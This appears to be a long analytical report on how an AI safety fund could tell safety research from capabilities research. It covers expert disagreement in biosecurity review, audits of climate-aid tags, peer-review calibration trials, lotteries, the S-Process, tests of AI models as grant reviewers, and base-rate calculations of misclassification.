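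The team had deliberately chosen projects that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, which lowers agreement. The experts also worked alone and couldn't ask the students for more information. But they disagreed just as widely about the field as a whole. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research that could be misused in the way the government's definition describes ranged from 3 to 100 per cent.

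A small panel can easily be unanimous by chance even when a minority of experts would object. Two of the eight experts who answered the question wanted to stop one project, and one of eight wanted to stop another. If a share *p* of all experts would object, a random panel of five has a (1 − *p*)⁵ chance of including no objector. Using the observed shares for *p*, that chance is 24 per cent for the first project and 51 per cent for the second.

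Reviewers' risk ratings had no significant correlation with their excitement about a project or the benefits they expected from it. This is encouraging for a safety fund, because these reviewers kept risk and benefit fairly separate, whereas the Marie Curie raters seemed to let one general opinion influence every score. However, the study covered only four projects, so it could have missed a modest correlation.

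### US biology policy in 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces rules built around a list of pathogens with rules based on what the research could lead to. President Trump's May 2025 order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the previous policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

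With a list of pathogens, reviewers can sort projects by topic, but the new policy requires them to forecast outcomes. It classifies research as dangerous, and bans it, if the research has a "substantial risk" of one of the listed outcomes. Research that "could potentially" lead to one is classified as potentially dangerous and may still get funding after an independent review. The policy doesn't specify what probability separates the two categories.

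Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either class, and their institution must certify the statement. Funding agencies then check the statements for proposals they are considering. The independent review body may also audit up to 25 per cent of statements that a project is not of concern. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work that arises unexpectedly can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

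Random audits of the negative statements would show how many cases the first check missed, which grant programmes rarely learn. It's too early to know whether the audits will work. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and an earlier suspension of potentially dangerous research remains in force until they have issued it and the review system is in place.

### Recoding climate aid

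Since 1998, governments that give foreign aid have reported whether each project helps to limit climate change. They use a tag called a Rio marker, under rules from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A score of 2 means limiting climate change is the project's principal objective, 1 means it is a significant objective, and 0 means it isn't an objective. Donors tag their own projects, and nobody checks the tags systematically.

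Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, compared climate tags with the descriptions of 636,962 projects that 21 donors reported for 1995 to 2008. They searched the descriptions for keywords, read the ones the search found, and rechecked every case in which they disagreed with a donor. The 10,414 tagged projects included a film festival about love, tobacco control in New Zealand's aid programme, and a study of elephant calls. Of all the tagged projects, 41 per cent were relevant to climate change, 31 per cent clearly were not, and 28 per cent had descriptions with too little detail to judge.

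The official definition covered only mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gases or removing them from the air. Michaelowa and Michaelowa also accepted adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change, because many donors had misread the rule. Their counts make it possible to calculate the donors' accuracy under both definitions:

| | Mitigation or adaptation | Mitigation only |
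|---|---|---|
| Relevant and tagged | 4,321 | 2,798 |
| Relevant but not tagged | 12,238 | 3,254 |
| Tagged but not relevant | 3,226 (and 2,867 unclear) | 7,616 (including unclear) |
| Neither relevant nor tagged | 614,310 | 623,294 |
| Sensitivity | 26% | 46% |
| Specificity | 99.5% (without unclear cases) | 98.8% |
| Share of tags that were right | 41% | 27% |

Under the broader definition, donors wrongly tagged only about one in 200 irrelevant projects, but relevant projects were so rare that these mistakes made up nearly a third of all tags. The sensitivity figures are probably too low because donors never assessed many of the untagged projects.

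The OECD introduced a separate tag for adaptation in 2010. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues read the titles and descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had given this tag for 2012 (*Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, 2017). They found that 25 per cent qualified, 66 per cent had no explicit adaptation aim and 8 per cent had too little information. Donors had counted $10.1 billion as adaptation-related, but the qualifying projects were worth $2.35 billion. Tags that marked adaptation as a "significant" objective were much less reliable than those that marked it as a "principal" one.

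In response to earlier audits, the OECD had argued that keyword searches miss relevant projects, that donors may know more than their short public descriptions reveal, and that a small grant shouldn't count as much as a huge one. Weikmans and colleagues addressed the first and third objections by reading every description and counting the money. They answered the second by citing the OECD's own rule that a project's documentation must state the adaptation aim explicitly. This is only a partial answer, because the full documents could state an aim that the database entry leaves out. They also did only one round of coding, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed.

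Donors' own reviews suggest that many adaptation tags are wrong, even if 66 per cent is too high. A Swedish review found that only half of Sweden's tags were correct, and Weikmans and colleagues report similar results for Switzerland and Finland.

### Careless or self-serving?

Much of the mistagging looks careless. Donors failed to tag 3,254 projects that did aim to limit climate change. A government trying to inflate its figures would have started with those, since tagging them would have been correct. When Weikmans and colleagues sorted the projects by their actual purpose, the largest group of errors was environmental projects with no adaptation component. Someone in a hurry, or without training in climate policy, could easily mistake such projects for adaptation.

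Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that wrong climate tags on aid projects varied with donors' politics, which careless errors shouldn't do. They reasoned that governments gain support from voters who care about the environment if their aid looks climate-friendly, and that a false tag achieves this without taking money from other projects. When Green parties' share of seats in a donor's parliament rose by one percentage point over time, the share of its aid projects with a climate tag rose by 0.1 points, regardless of the projects' content. Wrong tags were less common under left-wing governments, perhaps because these governments did more real climate work. More effective bureaucracies also made fewer wrong tags, which fits with carelessness.

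Michaelowa and Michaelowa call the political effects relatively small. They are small as a share of all projects, but large relative to the share with a clearly wrong tag, which was only about 0.5 per cent. An extra percentage point of Green seats raises that share by 0.1 percentage points in one of their models, a fifth of its value, and by 0.02 points in another, or 4 per cent of its value. Politics may therefore matter a good deal, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

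Even a systematic error can be honest. Officials in a country where voters worry about the climate may sincerely believe that more projects are related to it. Junghans and Harmeling, who audited the 2010 adaptation tags for the campaign group Germanwatch, listed hasty coding, unclear definitions and political motives among the possible causes. The evidence isn't enough to distinguish deliberate exaggeration from wishful thinking, but either would give a funder the same misleading total.

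### What made a label checkable, and who gained from it

| | RLHF | H5N1 papers | Climate aid tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged first | The researchers themselves | An advisory board | Donor governments |
| Who checked later | Other researchers, in public debate | The same board | Independent researchers |
| Time between | About 5 years | About 3 months | 2 to 15 years |
| Result | No agreement | Advice reversed, with a split vote on one paper | Most tags wrong or unsupported |
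| Who gained from a generous label | The researchers and OpenAI | The authors, the journals and the officials who wanted the dispute to end | Donor governments |

Outsiders could check the climate tags because the tags mostly concern a project's topic, which a reader can compare with a written definition. The disputes about RLHF and the flu papers were about the effects of the research, and people made more arguments over time without agreeing on an answer. An AI safety fund could therefore expect a later audit to catch proposals that were never about safety, but it could not expect the audit to settle how much a safety project advanced capabilities.

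Donor governments paid for the aid and labeled it themselves, so a generous label can benefit a funder as well as an applicant. A safety fund that reports its safety spending to its own donors has the same incentive. It could have outsiders reclassify a random sample of funded and rejected applications without telling them the original decisions.

Applicants have a more direct reason to relabel their work. NSF's exclusion clause, for example, encourages them to describe a gain in general performance as something else. Suppose a mislabelled project wins a grant worth *G*, the fund audits a share *a* of its grants, the auditors recognise a false label with probability *q*, and the applicant then pays a penalty *L*. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if

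*aqL* > *G*.

Climate donors faced almost no audits and no penalty, so nothing discouraged them from tagging projects generously as climate aid. If a safety fund audited a quarter of its grants and its auditors recognised half of the false labels, the penalty would have to be worth more than eight grants to deter false labelling. Few funders could impose that. Better auditors would reduce the penalty needed, but experts who disagree as much as the biosecurity reviewers did can't reliably tell a false label from an honest difference of opinion. Heavy penalties would also punish applicants who had described their work sincerely, and might drive them away from projects where safety and capabilities overlap.

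## Trials of ways to reduce noise and improve calibration

If later audits can't establish what a project contributed to capabilities, a fund has to get better judgements before it awards the money. Most methods funders have tried aim to reduce noise. Hesselberg and colleagues use Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's classification of noise into three parts. Level noise arises because some reviewers are stricter than others on everything. Pattern noise arises because a reviewer is harsher than colleagues on particular kinds of proposal. Occasion noise is the difference between the scores one reviewer would give the same proposal on different days. Most trials have measured only whether reviewers agree more, which they can do without becoming more accurate.

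### An eleven-minute video

Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch a short video about NIH's scoring scale, which runs from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), or to watch no video. The presenter explained what each score means, what counts as a minor, moderate or major weakness, and how small differences in scores can decide who gets funded. The professors then scored four one-sentence descriptions of proposals. The descriptions came word for word from NIH's definitions, so each had a correct score. For example, the correct score for a strong proposal with many minor weaknesses was 4.

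Reviewers who had seen the video gave the correct score 74 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those who had not. Their ICC was 0.89, compared with 0.61 for the others, but both figures are very uncertain because there were only four descriptions. Experienced reviewers, who had served on 19 panels on average, said they knew the scale much better than novices did, but they scored no more accurately. Without the video, both experienced reviewers and novices scored the weaker proposals too generously.

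The gain in accuracy is limited to knowing what the scores mean. Nobody read a proposal, and a reviewer who knows exactly what a 4 means can still be wrong about whether a weakness is minor. Sattler and colleagues say their results are probably a best case. The Norwegian records also suggest little to gain on real proposals, since adjusting for each reviewer's general strictness reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent.

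*What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial by the British Medical Journal in which reviewers who took a self-taught course found more errors in manuscripts, but the improvement didn't last. A safety fund could show its reviewers a short video before every round at almost no cost. The video would probably do more good by explaining the fund's definition of safety research, with examples of how borderline cases such as adversarial robustness were decided, than by explaining the scale.

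### Telling reviewers how they score

*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with real proposals at the Norwegian Foundation Dam. The researchers randomly assigned 42 reviewers to two kinds of feedback. Each reviewer in one group received two personal reports comparing their average score, spread of scores and share of proposals called ineligible with the whole committee's. The first report came before they started and the second came ten days before the deadline, when they could still change their scores. The other group received a single report on the committee as a whole.

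The personal reports made no clear difference to the scores. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points in the group with personal reports and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the other. Both groups may have improved because of the feedback or another year of experience. The trial can't separate these explanations because every reviewer got some feedback. With so few reviewers, it could also have missed a small benefit.

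The trial also produced a result relevant to sorting proposals by topic. Before scoring a proposal, each reviewer had to say whether it was eligible for the programme. Pairs of reviewers gave the same answer 87 per cent of the time, but largely because reviewers said yes to 92 per cent of proposals. The published counts give a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of only 0.14. When one reviewer called a proposal ineligible, the other agreed just 21 per cent of the time.

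Personal feedback didn't help here either. Agreement on eligibility rose from 86 to 93 per cent in the group with the general report and hardly changed in the group with personal reports, though Hesselberg and colleagues suspect this difference is an accident of the data. A yes-or-no question about eligibility clearly doesn't guarantee good agreement, but a safety fund that receives many plainly unsuitable proposals might see much better agreement than this health programme did.

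### What a meeting changes

Discussion is the usual remedy for disagreement, and the NIH experiment that Carnes and Pier described is the best test of it. The full account is by Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*. Four panels drew on the same set of applications. Three members of a panel read each application closely, and the rest of the panel joined the discussion and the final scoring. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha:

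| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Three assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Before discussion, the averages from different panels agreed slightly. They agreed more than single reviewers did because averages are less noisy. After discussion, the panels' averages no longer agreed.

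The team filmed the meetings and found 71 moments when reviewers explained or challenged the meaning of a score. In one case, two panels had given the same application an average of 3.0 before discussion, where lower is better. In one panel, all three assigned reviewers had already moved to 4 during the discussion. The chair then remarked that the concerns raised were serious for such a good score, and all three promptly changed to 5. That panel's final score was 50 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90, while the other panel's was 30. Each panel seems to have worked out its own meaning for the numbers.

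The experiment suggests that discussion doesn't bring different panels' scores closer together, but it doesn't firmly establish that discussion pushes them further apart. On the 12 applications that more than one panel discussed, the gap between panels grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points. Some widening was to be expected, because panels discussed only applications in the better half of their early scores, so any application that several panels discussed must have had fairly similar early scores. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed 65 applications and discussion didn't make the scores more reliable. The committees at NeurIPS in 2021 and the pairs of safety researchers in *TASTE* didn't move closer together either.

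Panel meetings also change relatively few funding decisions. Some studies estimate that discussion moves 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line, according to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*. The effect can be larger when the second stage of review brings in different people. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funder whose second stage included patients and other non-scientists. Only 13 of the 25 proposals with the best final scores had been in the top 25 before that stage. Neither figure shows whether the changes improved the decisions.

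A meeting is still useful for correcting misreadings, which caused about a sixth of the disagreements in *TASTE*. A fund could hold a short meeting to correct them, then have members score again in private.

### Separate questions before an overall judgement

Kahneman, Sibony and Dan Lovallo propose a stricter procedure, the mediating assessments protocol, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. It has five main steps:

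1. Before looking at any case, the decision makers choose a handful of questions that matter most.
2. Assessors answer each question separately, using only the evidence on that question and without hearing each other's answers.
3. They rate each answer by comparison with known cases. An investor judging a company's founders, for example, asks whether they belong with the best few founders the firm has met or with the second quarter.
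4. The group reviews the ratings one question at a time, and nobody comments on the case as a whole.
5. Only when all the ratings are on display does the group discuss the overall decision.

The group should look at make-or-break questions first, and it can stop early if it finds a fact that rules the case out. The delay is meant to stop an early impression from influencing everything that follows.

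The idea comes from job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman replaced the Israeli army's overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as sociability and punctuality. The average of the six predicted recruits' later performance better than the old ratings had. The interviewers' intuitive judgement, made after they had scored all six traits, was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. Dozens of later studies have found structured interviews more accurate than unstructured ones.

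This evidence of accuracy is about judging recruits rather than research, and there is much less evidence about decisions on projects. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol told its inventors that the firm had made better decisions in several cases, but measuring the effect would take years.

*Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) is the closest test on scientific work. People at scientific conventions rated talks with either one overall score or a separate score on each of five criteria. The study was prompted by NIH's decision not to adopt separate ratings because nobody had tested them on scientific material. Separate scores produced higher agreement between raters in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Agreement was also higher with separate scores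 for posters, but that difference could have been chance. Some improvement is expected because averaging five ratings cancels some of a rater's momentary errors. The study measured only agreement, so the raters who used five criteria may have been no better at recognising good science.

Separate scores also help less if reviewers don't judge each criterion independently. The Marie Curie raters scored every criterion to match their general opinion of the proposal. To prevent this, a fund could have reviewers answer one question for all their proposals before starting the next, or give different questions to different reviewers.

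### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts without a meeting. Each expert answers a question privately. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the experts answer again. The organiser repeats this until the answers stop changing much, and then usually takes the median. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to defer to a famous colleague or defend an earlier answer in public.

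The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion between experts. For a quantity, each expert first gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the probability that the true value lies in that range. The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who makes sure they understand the question in the same way and consider evidence on both sides. They don't have to reach a consensus; each expert makes a second estimate in private, and the organiser averages the second estimates.

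Experts choose different levels of confidence for their ranges, so the organiser rescales the ranges before combining them. If an expert's best estimate is *B*, the lowest value is *L*, and the stated confidence is *c* per cent, the lower end of an 80 per cent range is roughly

*B* − (*B* − *L*) × 80/*c*.

If an expert gives a best estimate of 30 and a lowest value of 20 with 50 per cent confidence, the organiser moves the lower end to 14. The organiser adjusts the upper end in the same way.

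The best evidence for this approach is the accuracy of the repliCATS groups, which used the IDEA protocol to forecast whether studies would replicate. The pairs in *TASTE* followed a similar procedure on proposals, which had no results yet, and agreement between pairs didn't increase. Anonymity doesn't fully prevent reviewers from influencing each other either. Reviewers in Lane and colleagues' study lowered their own scores after seeing low ones, even though they didn't know who had given them.

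### A form for a safety panel

The form below combines these methods. Its sample answers are about an invented proposal for a detector that uses a model's internal activity to tell when the model is about to state something it represents as false.

| Item | What the reviewer writes | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Does the project meet the fund's written definition of safety research? Which sentence of the proposal decides it? | Yes, the statement of aims |
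| Safety benefit | If the project works, how much would it reduce harm, from 0 to 10? Give a best estimate and a range. | 6 (3 to 8) |
| Capability benefit | If it works, how much would it help developers build stronger models, from 0 to 10? Give a best estimate and a range. | 4 (1 to 7) |
| Route | Who would use it to build stronger models, and how? | Developers could train models to satisfy the detector and so answer more accurately |
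| Confidence | How likely is it that experts who see the finished work will score it within each range? | Safety 70%, capability 50% |
| Forecasts | How likely are two specific results within 18 months? | 40% that the detector works on a model it wasn't built for; 25% that another team uses it to raise general accuracy |
| Overall | Should the fund support it? Answer last. | Yes |

Each reviewer would fill in the form alone. The fund would label several points on each scale with well-known past projects, so that a 6 means roughly the same thing to everyone. Asking for a route would make reviewers explain a worry about capabilities in terms others can check, and would give the fund something besides scores to discuss.

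Whether one person should score both benefits depends on the kind of mistakes reviewers make. If the errors in each score have variance *E* and correlate at *ρ*, the error in the difference between the scores has variance

2*E*(1 − *ρ*).

Reviewers who call the projects they like safe and the ones they dislike risky make opposite errors on the two scales. If *ρ* is −0.5, the error variance is 3*E*, and using different people for the two scores would reduce it to 2*E*. But reviewers who tend to give high scores err in the same direction on both scales. In that case it is better for one person to give both scores, because subtracting one score from the other removes much of the shared error. A fund could find out which pattern its reviewers show by having several people score both benefits for a few dozen old proposals.

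A fund might also rank projects by safety benefit alone, without subtracting a capability score, and use a high capability score only as a reason to get more opinions. Nobody has tested a scoring form like this, so a fund should compare it with its current form on the same proposals before adopting it.

### Scoring forecasts

The last two items on the form before the overall judgement are meant to help reviewers find out when they are wrong. Reviewers learned from the Norwegian reports whether they were unusual, but not whether they were wrong. To improve calibration, a reviewer has to state a probability, learn what happened, and see a score.

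The Brier score, which Ren and colleagues calculated for AI models, also suits reviewers because they can expect the best (lowest) score by stating the probability they really believe. A reviewer who thinks a project has a 30 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.46 for claiming 80 per cent.

Forecasters seem to improve with practice when they learn the outcomes quickly. Weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained, are usually well calibrated. In the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments on world events for US intelligence agencies, volunteers who took about an hour of training had Brier scores (a measure of accuracy) 6 to 11 per cent better than those who didn't, but most of the questions resolved within months.

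Research funders get outcomes much more slowly. Suppose that when a reviewer says 80 per cent, the event happens only 60 per cent of the time. A fund would need about 36 resolved forecasts at that level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the overconfidence by the usual statistical standard. If the fund supports five of the 20 proposals the reviewer reads each year, and the reviewer makes one such forecast about each funded proposal, collecting enough forecasts takes about seven years, by which time the advice may concern models that nobody uses any more.

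The most important outcomes may never be known. Nobody will observe a catastrophe that a project prevented, and people still dispute how reinforcement learning from human feedback affected capabilities. A fund can ask reviewers to predict nearer-term results, such as whether a method works on a second model or whether a company adopts it. But reviewers could become well calibrated on these predictions and still be poor judges of whether the method makes AI safer.

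The fund could speed up learning by pooling forecasts from all its reviewers, which would reveal shared overconfidence much sooner than individual records would. It could also let new reviewers practise on old projects whose results it knows but they don't. Wen and colleagues' pairs of AI ideas would suit this, since a reviewer could judge dozens in a day and get the answers immediately. The fund should keep some pairs for a final test, because reviewers may learn only patterns specific to one set of examples.

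### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Some funders accept that they can't rank similar proposals and choose among them at random. Since 2021 the Swiss National Science Foundation has allowed its panels to draw lots among proposals close to the funding line. Its statisticians developed a method that adjusts for how strict each reviewer is and estimates each proposal's rank, with a range of uncertainty. Proposals whose whole range lies above the line get funded, those whose whole range lies below it don't, and the rest go into the draw. In 2022 the British Academy went further and began a trial with its small research grants. Its assessors decide only which applications are good enough, and a draw among these determines which get funded.

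How much a lottery costs in quality depends on how reliable the scores are. Suppose a panel's average scores have reliability *R* and standard deviation *σ*, and both the quality of proposals and the errors are normally distributed. If two proposals' scores differ by *d*, the chance that the one with the higher score is really better is

Φ((*d*/*σ*) × √(*R* / (2(1 − *R*)))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With *R* at 0.5, as for some of the Norwegian panels, and scores a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the chance is 56 per cent. A coin toss would do almost as well. At a full standard deviation apart it is 76 per cent, and a draw would waste useful information.

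A lottery saves reviewers from arguing over differences they can't detect, and it stops reputation from deciding close cases. It doesn't make reviewers more accurate or consistent, and it doesn't remove any bias in which proposals enter the draw. If a fifth of the proposals in a safety fund's draw are really capabilities projects, about a fifth of the winners will be too, so the fund still needs to check each proposal's likely effects before the draw.

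A random draw is better for calibration than ordinary selection, though, because winners and losers differ only by luck, so the fund can follow both groups and measure what its money achieved. A fund could also support a few rejected proposals at random to begin learning what safety research its panel misses, though it would sometimes pay for work that its reviewers thought was bad.

### Combining separate recommenders

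The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, uses its reviewers' separate valuations instead of making them agree on a ranking. In its S-Process, each reviewer, called a recommender, states how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has. An algorithm then allocates money according to each recommender's valuations in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Recommenders adjust their valuations as they discuss applications, and the funder decides how much to defer to each recommender.

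A small invented case shows how this differs from averaging. Two recommenders, A and B, have $200,000 each and allocate it in steps of $100,000. The numbers are the values they put on an applicant's first and second $100,000:

| Applicant | A's values | B's values | Average values |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, then 4 | 9, then 3 | 9.5, then 3.5 |
| Q | 6, then 5 | 2, then 1 | 4, then 3 |
| R | 1, then 0 | 8, then 6 | 4.5, then 3 |

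A goes first and gives P $100,000. B would also have given P the first $100,000, but P's next $100,000 is worth only 3 to B, so B gives the money to R. A then supports Q, and B supports R again. R ends up with $200,000, twice as much as P or Q, although A thinks R is nearly worthless. If the fund allocated the same $400,000 by the average of A's and B's values, P would get $200,000, and Q and R would get $100,000 each.

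The process therefore gives an unusual project a chance if one recommender believes in it, which a panel average often wouldn't. In 2025, twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, with six in the main track and three each in the freedom and fairness tracks. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), they recommended a total of $34.33 million, including $3.58 million from a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's values.

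Thirty of the 88 recommendations on the list got all their money from a single track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1,561,000 from the freedom track and $46,000 from the main track, while SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, got $1,423,000 from the main track and $77,000 from the freedom track. These gaps partly reflect real disagreement, but they don't measure its size, because a recommender who likes an organisation may give it nothing if somebody else has already given it enough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned the same three tracks for its main round in 2026, with the same numbers of recommenders, and it warns applicants that new recommenders may have different opinions of their work.

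A fund worried about capabilities takes a risk when it supports a project because one person is enthusiastic. If R in the example were a capabilities project and only A had recognised this, A couldn't have stopped it. The fund could give each recommender a veto, but that could block many good safety projects. If each of twelve recommenders wrongly objected to 5 per cent of them, and their errors were independent, they would block 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Requiring two or three objections would be a reasonable compromise. There appears to be no trial comparing the S-Process with an ordinary panel, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

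### AI models as reviewers

A fund could easily add reviewers by having an AI model read every proposal with the same instructions, as many times as it likes. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether models can recognise weak research plans. They took papers submitted to ICLR and used a model to reduce each to a hypothesis and a plan for experiments, without the results. They kept 1,099 on which the conference's reviewers had largely agreed, 641 with sound methods and 458 with weak ones, and left out the middling cases.

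Twelve models then judged whether each plan was sound. Under standard instructions they passed 74 per cent of the weak plans on average. The team also tried strict instructions to call a plan weak unless it was clearly strong:

| Model | Weak plans passed, standard | Sound plans passed, standard | Weak plans passed, strict | Sound plans passed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
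| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 97% | 28% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 95% | 6% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 11% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 98% | 99% | 61% | 76% |
| Average of all 12 | 74% | 92% | 20% | 36% |

Strict instructions mostly made the models reject more plans, both sound and weak. On average, the pass rate for sound plans was 18 percentage points higher than for weak plans under standard instructions, and 16 points higher under strict ones. GPT-5.4, the best model under standard instructions, rejected every plan under strict ones. A fund that doesn't test its instructions could easily end up with a useless reviewer.

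The conference's reviewers had seen the results as well as the plans, which may have influenced their opinion of the methods. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without results, one researcher per plan. Under standard instructions, the models still passed 65 per cent of the plans that these researchers judged weak.

The published percentages imply that the researchers rejected 191 of the 208 plans the conference had labelled weak (92 per cent) and accepted 69 of the 119 it had labelled sound (58 per cent), for a kappa of 0.53. GPT-5.4 rejected 73 per cent of the same weak plans and accepted 56 per cent of the sound ones. No model matched the researchers on both measures under either set of instructions. This is one of the more encouraging results for human reviewers, though the plans were chosen because earlier reviewers had found them clearly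 good or clearly bad.

Models may still help catch gross mistakes. When the team altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77 per cent to 1 per cent. But a project with sound methods isn't necessarily safety research, and a careful plan for training a stronger model would probably pass this test.

The newest models Ho and colleagues tested were of the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation. Stronger models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5, which did best in *TASTE* but scored barely above chance, so the 74 per cent figure may be out of date. Before relying on a newer model, a fund could run it on its own past applications, with several versions of the instructions, and check whether it separates good applications from bad ones or only scores them all lower.

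## Estimating how many proposals a safety fund would misclassify

Nobody appears to have measured how often a safety fund's reviewers mistake capabilities research for safety research, or the reverse. A fund can still estimate how many proposals it would misclassify by assuming plausible error rates. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80 per cent of safety proposals (sensitivity) and rejects 80 per cent of the others (specificity).

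These figures are assumptions, but people do about as well on a similar task. Medical researchers reviewing the literature on a question first sort thousands of abstracts by relevance. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, had 280 people do this with written criteria after a training exercise. A single reader recognised 86.6 per cent of the relevant studies and rejected 79.2 per cent of the irrelevant ones, judged against two published reviews. Reviewers at a safety fund would know more about their field and read more than an abstract. But grant applicants may relabel their work to suit the funder, whereas medical authors have no reason to disguise what a study is about.

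### Why the base rate matters

Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity. Safety proposals that the panel accepts make up a share *bs* of all proposals, and other proposals that it accepts by mistake make up (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*). The share of accepted proposals that are truly safety research is therefore

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*)).

The table gives this share for three base rates, and shows how much a better reviewer would help:

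| Base rate | Both 80% | Sensitivity raised to 90% | Specificity raised to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 82% | 89% |
| 30% | 63% | 66% | 77% |
| 8.3% | 27% | 29% | 42% |

At a base rate of 8.3 per cent, nearly three quarters of the accepted proposals would not be safety research, even though the reviewer classifies 80 per cent of all proposals correctly. Higher specificity helps much more than higher sensitivity, because most proposals are not safety research and even a low error rate on them produces many false acceptances.

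This calculation is often easier with odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a proposal is safety research by *s*/(1 − *t*), which is 4 when both rates are 80 per cent. A base rate of 30 per cent means odds of 30 to 70, which become 120 to 70, or a probability of 63 per cent.

The medical review *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* shows that when the base rate is very low, most flagged items can be false positives. Volunteers screened 10,198 records, of which 123 were eligible. They flagged 695 records, including 109 of the eligible ones, so 84 per cent of the flagged records were ineligible. The reviewers put the volunteers' specificity at 96 per cent (the counts give 94 per cent if the final list is the standard). Some of the ineligible records may have been reasonable to flag from the abstract alone. The reviewers then read the full texts, but a fund that awards money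 after the first screening has no second check.

### The base rate among applicants

The 8.3 per cent is the share of 2026 conference papers that a language model labelled as safety research. The share among proposals to a safety fund is probably much higher, because most AI researchers have no interest in safety funding, while people who already work on safety apply in large numbers.

The wording of a call also affects who applies. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* encouraged people to send a short expression of interest even if they were unsure whether their project fitted. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme, required no earlier work on alignment and sought researchers new to it. Such calls attract good people whom a narrower call would miss, but they probably lower the base rate. A call that lists its exclusions, as NSF's did, should raise the base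 rate, unless applicants respond by describing the same projects differently. If they do, the base rate stays the same and the reviewers' specificity falls.

Funders publish how many applications they receive and accept, which isn't enough to calculate a base rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The programme received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, so the 700 or so it rejected at the first stage could include hundreds of relevant proposals that failed on another criterion. UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports over 300 applications for 20 grants in another programme, and these totals have the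 same limitation.

A funder could easily publish more useful data. *David Kristoffersson's Quick takes* suggests that AI safety funders score every application on the reasons it did well or badly, then release the statistics. The suggestion is meant to help applicants, but the statistics would also show what share of applications reviewers considered off-topic.

The fund would then have to correct that share for the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers accept a share *q* of proposals as safety research, the true base rate is

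*b* = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

If sensitivity and specificity are both 80 per cent and reviewers accept 38 per cent of proposals, the estimated base rate of safety research is 30 per cent. Reviewers would accept 20 per cent of proposals even if no applicant had proposed safety research. The estimate depends on the assumed error rates. If specificity were 70 per cent instead, the same acceptance rate would imply a base rate of only 16 per cent.

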